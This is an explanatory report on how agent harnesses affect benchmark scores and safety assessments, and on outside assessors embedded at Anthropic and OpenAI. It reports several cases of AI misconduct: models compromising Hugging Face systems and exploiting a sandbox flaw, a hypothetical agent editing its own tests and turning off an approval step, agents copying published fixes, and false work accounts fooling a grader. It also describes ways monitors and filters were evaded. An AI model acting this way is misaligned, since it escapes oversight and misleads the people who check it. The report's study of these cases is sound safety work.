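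In factorial testing, researchers run several models in several harnesses while keeping the tasks, grading and limits the same. The smallest useful test has two of each. Repeating each combination lets researchers separate the interaction between model and harness from noise. The cost depends on the size of the test. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on nine combinations, whereas Shi and colleagues used more than $300,000 of computing.

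Researchers can do this without a harness's source code if they can run the harness with different models. Claude Code is closed, but Liu and Han ran all seven of their models in it. Models from other companies had to connect through an extra layer of software, which might have put Claude Code at a disadvantage, so Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5.5, which needed no such layer. They estimated Claude Code's lead on the larger set at 0 to 4 points. Outsiders cannot run this kind of test on a harness that a company uses only internally, or on one that accepts only the company's own models.

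Zhang and colleagues want developers to disclose the harness in both kinds of test, using a structured record called a harness card. For each harness, their own paper lists the limits on steps and text, the retry rules, how the harness summarises old material, which checks it runs and when it returns to an earlier state.

### Judging the agent as a whole

One objection is that separating the model's contribution from the harness's is artificial, because nobody uses a model without a harness. A hospital that buys an agent to handle insurance claims needs to know how well the product works, not how much of its success comes from the model. Zhang and colleagues accept this argument for deployed products, but reply that people also use benchmark scores to compare models, which requires knowing what the harness contributed.

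The objection is right about buyers, who may still find a product's score useful when the harness is secret. But the score applies to the version the company tested, with the limits it set for the test. If the company gave the agent ten attempts at each task and allows customers only one, the hospital should expect worse results. The hospital cannot check for such a difference if the harness settings are secret. It could instead test the product on its own past claims, which would also show whether the agent can do the hospital's work.

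A score for the whole agent is much less useful to someone who wants to put the model in a different harness. It is also a poor guide to how the agent will perform if the vendor replaces the model but keeps the harness, because a harness that suits one model may not suit the next.

### What readers can infer when the harness is secret

If a developer reports a score of 70% without describing the harness, a reader who trusts the report can conclude that some system built on that model solved 70% of the tasks. The reader cannot conclude that the model would reach 70% in another harness. Comparing the score with a rival's is harder still, because the gap between them could have four sources:

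B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂) = model difference + harness difference + interaction + noise

When the harness is undisclosed, readers see only the combined result of model and harness. If one company reported GLM-5.1's 65.5% in the full harness and another reported GPT-5.4's 55.0% in the minimal one, GLM-5.1 would appear to be 10.5 points better. When both models ran in the same harness, the gap ranged from a 2.5-point lead for GPT-5.4 to a 2-point lead for GLM-5.1.

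When harnesses are undisclosed, no lead is large enough to prove that one model is better, but experiments give a rough idea of how much a lead means. In Yao and colleagues' results, the choice of harness moved the average scores of nine models by 5.0 to 9.5 points, and that of the tenth by 39. A lead of two or three points is therefore very weak evidence of a better model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that noise alone could produce a lead of that size, even with the same harness. A lead of 30 points is much more convincing if both harnesses are mature products designed for the task.

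If a company's score rises from 60% to 68% when it announces a new model, some of the gain may come from changes to the harness. To check, readers would need the new model's score in the old harness or the old model's score in the new one.

Some hidden settings change what the test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access. Had they published the scores without mentioning web access, readers would have taken copied answers as evidence of programming ability.

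In an extreme case, a harness can account for almost all of an agent's score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness handled the retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left these steps to the models and graded the records for accuracy, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. A reader who didn't know what the original harness did could have attributed the earlier scores to the models' ability.

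A developer can reduce this uncertainty without publishing its harness by also reporting the model's score in a public one. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Readers can compare the 45.9% with other models' scores in the standard harness, and treat the 55.4% as a result for the model and Claude Code together. If they had seen only the 55.4%, they might have attributed that score's entire lead over the other five models to Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

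## Safety assessment when parts of the agent are hidden

A safety finding, like a benchmark score, applies to a model and its harness together. An assessor who reports that an agent rarely takes forbidden actions has tested one model with one set of instructions, permissions and monitors. If the developer hides some of these, the finding may be wrong because the assessor tested a different harness from the one customers use, attributed to the model a result that the harness produced, overlooked a safeguard or a weakness, or tested a version that the developer later changed.

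### Testing a different harness

OpenAI has measured how much a safety result can depend on the harness. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its models compromised parts of the company's own research systems and third-party systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on hacking exercises. Using the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

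That figure comes from one evaluation, which OpenAI designed and ran. Gertler and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and warn against treating the result as a general safety multiplier. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates in its announcement, and the wording ("can drop over 100x") doesn't make clear whether the reduction was typical or the best case. The company also changed the harness and the system prompt together, so outsiders cannot tell which change contributed more to the reduction.

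Even so, a difference of that size could reverse an assessor's conclusion. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs in the developer's research harness and 0.1% of runs in the production harness. An assessor who ran 100 trials in the production harness would see no misbehaviour about nine times in ten, and could fairly report that the product seemed safe. In the research harness, the same model would misbehave in about ten of 100 runs. An assessor who had only that harness would greatly overstate the risk to customers.

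The assessor also needs to know where each safeguard runs. OpenAI had an automatic reviewer for its agents' actions and monitors that read its models' reasoning, but neither covered the July evaluations. The reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident. An accurate list of the safeguards OpenAI had in early July could still have misled an assessor about those evaluations.

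In July 2026, OpenAI advised that evaluations of models that work for long periods should reflect the kinds and lengths of runs that occur in real use. An assessor cannot follow this advice without knowing how long the product's harness lets an agent run.

### Separating the model's decisions from the harness's

Suppose an assessor sends the hypothetical invoice agent 50 fraudulent invoices for large sums, and it pays none of them. The model may have detected the fraud, or a permission rule may have stopped every payment above a set limit. If the rule stopped them and a customer later raises the limit above those sums, the customer will depend on the model's ability to detect fraud, which the assessor never tested.

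Zhang and colleagues developed an "ownership" test for this problem in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, their September 2026 study of agents that collect trade records. The assessor first lists the decisions that a claim is about, and then finds out whether the model or the harness makes each one. The result supports a claim about the model only if

D(claimed) ⊆ D(model)

where D(claimed) is the set of decisions in the claim and D(model) is the set that the harness leaves to the model. If the harness makes any of the claimed decisions, the assessor can hand them back to the model and test again, or describe the result as a property of the whole system.

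To measure how well a model makes choices, a test also needs those choices to vary and affect the outcome. In one version of the trade-record test, the model could retry or skip a page after a fault. No model skipped a page in 120 runs, so the experiment could not measure how well the models make that choice, and more runs of the same kind would not have helped.

Seven models from three providers submitted identical files because the benchmark's original harness made all the important decisions. An outsider can check for identical submissions without reading source code, as long as the harness accepts other models. Access to the code makes the test much easier. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the source code of three harnesses, it correctly attributed 13 or 14 of 15 decisions in each of three attempts.

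The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard measures whether models write correct requests to tools. The researchers could not run the ownership test on it because they could not inspect its harness, so they recorded ownership as "not probed", which never counts as a pass under their rules. They concluded only that a good score means the requests match a specification. By the same rule, the 50 unpaid invoices would be evidence about the product as currently configured, but not about the model.

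Zhang and colleagues designed the test to measure ability, and they have moved decisions from the harness to the model only on their own benchmark. Their evidence from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, is much weaker. Switching between its four harnesses changed one model's score by up to 0.267, but that is four of 15 tasks, and rerunning an unchanged agent changed the score by two tasks.

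They also found that an agent's account of its work can mislead an assessor. The benchmark's original scoring program checked the format of the submission and the agent's log, but never compared the records with the right answers. It gave invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same score as correct ones. A safety assessor who receives only the agent's summary of its actions could also accept a false account as true.

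### Overlooked weaknesses and safeguards

Companies often name safeguards such as human approval, command filters and monitoring without explaining how they work. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes what IBM Research found when it examined safeguards like these from the inside. In 2025, the team ran penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break in, on two proprietary agent products. One helped programmers find and fix faults in their code, and the other let customers build their own agents. Companies usually have stricter coding standards and security reviews than open-source projects, so the researchers wanted to know whether these products had avoided the weaknesses already known in open-source agents.

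Text written by outsiders could steer the programming assistant into actions that its developers had not intended. The testers ran their own code on the servers behind both products, and the isolation around that code was too weak to contain them.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the programming assistant with access to its source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a separate copy of the system to attack. They write that they could have done the test without seeing the code, but that it made their analysis faster. Talking to the developers afterwards also helped them understand why the safeguards had failed. The developers had treated a user's decision to start the assistant as consent to everything it did, although the assistant could read instructions that attackers had hidden from the user. Their filter compared commands with fixed lists, which did not cover every way of causing the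 same effect. The monitoring system ignored the agent's activity because it came from a trusted internal service. Someone who had read only a short product description could have concluded that all three safeguards worked.

Two tests by one team cannot show how common these problems are, and the products may have improved since 2025. But the tests are good evidence against assuming that a closed product is secure because a company reviewed it internally.

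An agent with open code can still have safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect. The same team reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its defences included formal verification (mathematical proof that a design has certain properties) for six parts of the system. OpenClaw's developers had since removed the repository containing this work, so the researchers could not find out what had been proved.

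Assessors can also miss a working safeguard. Google's AlphaEvolve service has a filter that can silently discard prompts, so an assessor who sent a dangerous request might blame a technical fault or conclude that the model had refused.

### Changes after the test

A correct finding can go out of date when the developer changes the harness. In April 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, none of which affected the API, which programmers use to send requests directly to the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and effects of the changes.

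| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a fault then repeated on every turn | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to keep messages short | April 16 | April 20 | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

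Anthropic used the product itself to explain the first change to users. The deletion fault got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic's staff could not reproduce it at first, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Between March 4 and April 20, Claude Code ran without any of the three changes for only about six days. An assessor who tested it in February and published in April would probably have described a product that customers no longer had, and one who kept testing the model through the API would not have noticed the changes.

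Anthropic reported a loss of quality but no harm to safety. However, the deletion fault removed the agent's record of why it had taken earlier steps, and a similar fault could remove a user's instruction not to touch certain files.

*Grok’s Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) reported that, after a change in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and other extremist posts for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt, not the underlying model. A test of the same model a week earlier would have given no warning. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the team traced the problem to an update in upstream code and decided to publish the new system prompt. Outsiders can then check the prompt, but they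 still cannot see changes in the code that assembles it.

Other people can also change an agent after its assessment. Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug-pull" attack, in which an outside tool passes a security check and later changes but remains trusted. Some agents can change their own harness. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might look minor, but together they weaken the checks on the agent and expand what it can do. An assessor who had examined only the starting configuration would miss these edits.

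### Testing models in an open harness

Outsiders who cannot inspect a commercial agent can put its model in a harness they control. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for doing this with an open-source harness called Pi. A researcher sets up a baseline agent and changes one component, such as the system prompt, a tool or the agent's stored memories of the user. TRACE logs everything the harness sends to the model, so the researcher can confirm that nothing else has changed.

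Hagar used TRACE to test whether memories affect the sources an agent cites. Three models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, including one article that contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agent had either no memory of the user or one of nine short memories. Ten runs of every combination produced 3,000 answers.

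When the memory named a publisher the user liked, that publisher appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. A memory about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. A memory describing a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election increased citations of the misleading articles by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the six models. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for five of those points, citing the articles in 54% of answers with the memory and 24% without it. The OpenAI models never cited them.

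These results show that a model can respond strongly to a sentence or two that the user may never see, but Hagar cautions that TRACE does not reproduce products such as Claude Code and that its findings may not carry over to them. A product might never store such a memory, might not retrieve it for a question about elections, or might add instructions that cancel its effect. Real memories also build up over many conversations. TRACE cannot detect a safeguard or fault that exists only in the closed product, but it can help an assessor decide what to ask the developer.

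### Evidence of what an agent did

After an agent causes harm, an assessor needs records good enough to establish what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for this. The records must include the actions that matter and the events around them, such as blocked attempts and approvals. They must contain enough information to decide whether an action broke a rule and to trace who or what was responsible. They must also be protected from later alteration.

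One detail missing from a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company requires human approval before its agent makes a payment. If the log has no field for approvals, an assessor cannot tell whether the agent obeyed the rule. If the developer also withholds the log format, the assessor cannot discover this gap before the audit begins.

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The total is rough because the scanner placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence category. Security flaws are also an indirect measure of whether an agent keeps adequate records.

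Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Researchers tested a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record, linking each entry to the previous one so that later changes can be detected. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes at least a second to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged about six of 500 harmless calls. However, it was more reliable at recording which agent had acted than at recording who had delegated the task to that agent.

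The team also tried to recover evidence when logs were missing. It had each agent leave a faint statistical pattern in its text, and could then attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent in groups of four to six. The method works only if the developer builds in the pattern beforehand and gives the assessor the means to detect it. It also cannot establish whether an agent broke a rule.

All this evidence comes from open-source projects and the researchers' own tools, and the researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Commercial agents may keep better or worse internal records than these projects. Counts of published flaws cannot settle the question, because anyone can scan open code, while a closed product may have no published flaws only because no outsider has examined it.

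### Does secrecy protect the safeguards?

Developers argue that publishing their safeguards would help attackers, who could practise on a private copy of the system. The IBM tests partly support this, since testers worked faster with access to the code. But attackers could also practise on the programming assistant without its code by using it on their own projects, where it gave detailed replies when an attack failed. Secrecy can make both attacks and safety assessments slower and more expensive, and the delay may hurt an assessor with a deadline more than an attacker without one.

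The strength of the argument for secrecy depends on the component. It is weak for sandboxing, because a sound sandbox relies on technical limits that hold even when an attacker knows about them. A developer can publish the sandbox's design while withholding passwords, internal addresses and details of unfixed flaws.

Permission rules are a harder case. Customers need to know what an agent can do without asking, but a fraudster who knows that payments below $5,000 need no approval can send an invoice for $4,900. The developer could publish the kinds of action that require approval and keep the exact amounts private. A list of forbidden commands that works only while secret is a poor safeguard, because an attacker may find the gaps by trial and error.

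There is even less reason to keep standing instructions secret. Gertler and colleagues point out that these instructions guide the model but don't enforce anything, so mandatory checks need controls that the model cannot override. An agent that is safe only because attackers haven't read its instructions needs a better control. Instructions that list the warning signs of an attack are an exception, since an attacker who read them could learn to avoid those signs.

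A description of the agent's context, memory and tools could show an attacker where to plant malicious text. Much of this is easy to guess. For example, an agent that summarises web pages must pass their contents to the model. But an assessor needs the full details to test every route by which outside text can enter the agent. Details of orchestration and the execution runtime, such as the number of retries, are usually of little use to an attacker. Developers have mainly commercial reasons to withhold them, unless the harness itself would be dangerous if misused.

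The security argument for secrecy is strongest for verification and monitoring, because an attacker with a private copy of a detector could practise avoiding it. The developer can still disclose which activities the detector covers, how often it catches known attacks and how often it raises false alarms. The security argument does not justify hiding the detector from an assessor who has agreed to keep it confidential. Someone might steal the assessor's copy, but the developer could reduce that risk by letting the assessor examine the detector on its own computers.

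## What outside assessors are allowed to see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside the companies and examine material the public cannot see. The companies still control some of what these assessors can publish. In one case, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence an assessor had found most informative. Anyone who relies on such a report needs to know what the assessors could see and what the company removed.

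### Levels of access

Much of the case for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside audits of the leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access, in which an auditor sends requests to a system and sees only its outputs. The paper compared this with white-box access to the model's inner workings, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access reveals some of this internal information. The paper also introduced the term outside-the-box access for access to source code, training data, documents and internal test results.

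Black-box tests can reveal faults, but they cannot show that a system has none, because nobody can try every possible input. The results can also mislead if a developer that knows the tests changes how the system answers them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, the auditor doesn't learn what the model would have done without it.

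An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only look for bias in the model's answers, while a white-box auditor can also check whether its internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. Finding no detectable difference there is stronger evidence that the model will not pander to them than unbiased answers alone.

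Outside-the-box access mostly saves auditors time and helps them decide where to look. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can focus on what it hasn't, and one who has the developer's code doesn't have to rebuild it. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and now assesses OpenAI's, so they had a professional interest in wider access, but their technical arguments hold regardless.

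Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, an auditor could have complete white-box access to a model without knowing the permission rules in its harness, because the model's weights contain no information about the harness. For agent systems, a more useful division has four levels of access: queries; logs and settings; code and weights; and documents and staff. The table applies these levels to the eight harness components and gives examples of what each level adds.

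| Component | Queries only | Plus logs and settings | Code and weights | Documents and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Results and time taken | Order of steps | Rules for planning and stopping | Reasons for the design |
| Context and memory | Whether the agent recalls a fact | Text sent to the model | Rules for storing and deleting | Known memory faults |
| Tool and action interfaces | Visible actions | Every tool call and reply | Checks on tool inputs | Who maintains each tool |
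| Operational knowledge | Guesses from behaviour | Text of the instructions | How the harness assembles them | Why staff changed them |
| Sandboxing | Whether an escape attempt fails | Network and file limits | Flaws in the isolation | Past escapes |
| Permission model | Which requests need approval | Exact thresholds | Ways around the rules | How carefully people approve |
| Verification and monitoring | Errors that get through | What the monitors flagged | The detector itself | What staff do about alerts |
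| Execution runtime | Visible time-outs | Retries and interruptions | Recovery rules | Which versions ran when |

An assessor who could only query the hypothetical invoice agent might notice that doubtful invoices took longer, but would not know that a second model was checking them. An assessor with access to the logs would see the second model if the company recorded its calls, and one with access to the code would see when the harness uses it. Perhaps only the staff would know that the company had turned it off for its largest customers because it was too slow.

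Assessors with deeper access still need to run the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that its results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than stronger access. An assessor who read every line of an agent's code but never ran it could easily miss a fault that appears only in use. But query results reflect behavior in practice only if the assessor tests the harness that people use.

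### From testing models to working on site

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs.

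*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for embedded assessments, in which outsiders get roughly an employee's access, usually while working in the developer's offices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only send requests to the model would have had almost no chance of finding it.

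METR's next embedded assessment had tighter limits. In July and August 2026, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They asked how OpenAI had constructed the datasets they were analysing and requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts because the first was limited, but they did not have enough time or access to close every gap in their evidence. According to Charnock and colleagues, the assessors could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

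Readers also need to know whether a company has removed anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted additional information that was important to METR's conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether a company withheld a password or the main evidence for a finding.

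### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms.

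Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR therefore does not need to know in advance which files to ask for.

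Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but it cannot veto METR's reports. METR may tell readers whether it considers a redaction justified, but not what the company removed. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

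METR's report of November 5 shows how these terms can work in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment of whether AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews with staff. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

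The public still learned something from the access. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

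### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the broader assignments, in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, saved versions from different points in training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential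 information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem without the company knowing would have good reason to stay silent.

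Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot that starts in early December. It will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the limits:

- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce can use at least one model that OpenAI runs only internally, but cannot publish results about such models.
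- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- OpenAI pays for the computing and provides equipment and workspace, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment.

Transluce keeps editorial control and will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused. It will give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

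METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results. It has access to saved versions of the model from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and records from OpenAI's monitors. METR can set its own priorities within the run and can repeat its searches and experiments as new questions arise. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors, and METR published a proposal for it in October.

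Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. Its researchers will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though the company also plans to publish findings.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic promised broad access, similar to that of its own risk assessors | OpenAI agrees a separate scope with each assessor; it rules on Transluce's requests for more |
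| Who can redact or delay? | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Is there a veto? | No | No general veto, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplied free tokens | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for its computing |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told MPR News that the assessments at OpenAI were very narrow in scope and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat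 from Altman's promise.

What assessors examine matters, as does the depth of their access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the models' alignment. The assessments OpenAI has announced concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None appears to focus on sandboxing or permissions, although OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in their sandbox during the Hugging Face incident.

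### Dependence on the developer

Critics doubt that assessors can act as a check on companies that choose to admit them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges contends that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants.

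METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it assesses to criticise them. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR based its own view partly on its tests of the model and the lack of public reports of such automation.

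Anthropic could still end the arrangement, so one critical review does not resolve the objection about authority. Refusing payment also does not make an assessor fully independent. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies supply the access and tokens it uses for evaluations and research. An assessor that annoyed every leading developer would struggle to do its work.

Charnock and colleagues propose ways to reduce this dependence. The developer would agree the terms in advance and provide any relevant information an assessor requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain. Assessors would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body. By this standard, Anthropic's ongoing arrangement is stronger than a pilot of six weeks or four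 months.

To address developers' fears about their reputations, they also mention exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before the findings appear. Such clauses would weaken the assessment, because a company could in effect veto publication when the findings were most damaging.

Common standards would make the terms easier to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for assessors, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But a standard cannot force a company to give assessors access. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is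 voluntary, though the government has since set deadlines.

### Findings that others cannot check

Confidential evidence also makes it hard to judge the assessor. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast depended on how it analysed the data. Its main measurement gave a ratio of 1.9, other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Without the evidence, outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement about which choice was best.

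This example also shows that narrow categories for redaction can still cover most of the information that matters to an assessment. Anthropic considers information about its computing and training commercially sensitive, and an assessment of how fast its models are improving needs that kind of information. An assessment of permission rules might lose less to redaction, because readers could often understand a weakness without seeing training data or model architecture.

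Redaction statements help readers decide how much trust a report requires. METR's November report required much more trust than its *Frontier Risk Report*. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the assessors also try to mark where non-public evidence influenced their conclusions. That evidence included a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages redacted from the public version of an earlier report. These labels show where the hidden evidence matters, but not whether METR interpreted it correctly.

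Someone else with access would have to check that. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but it is part of the organisation being assessed. A second outside team could repeat the analysis instead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If METR recorded its method precisely enough, another assessor could run the same test inside Anthropic without either assessor publishing the data.

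### The risk of leaks

Developers have reason to worry about the security of outside organisations. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident gave the attackers sensitive information, but it regarded both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

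Working on site removes some of this risk, because sensitive files can stay on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues also describe remote methods that keep a model's weights on the developer's servers. An assessor could design a test on a mock version of the model and data, then have the developer run it on the real ones. This would protect the weights, but the assessor would have to trust that the developer had run the test on the right system.

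However, on-site assessors may learn more than the company intended by overhearing conversations or seeing projects outside their assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors' work, having them use company-owned devices and limiting what they can take away. They also recommend a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. AI companies already accept a similar risk from their own staff, who may be able to move directly to a competitor.

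Confidentiality agreements cannot prevent every disclosure. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that voluntarily admits assessors may therefore create records that a court can later demand. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors notify the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to protect sensitive material. Those steps would help protect trade secrets, but a competitor that refused an assessment would still have less to disclose.

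## Describing a harness without publishing its code

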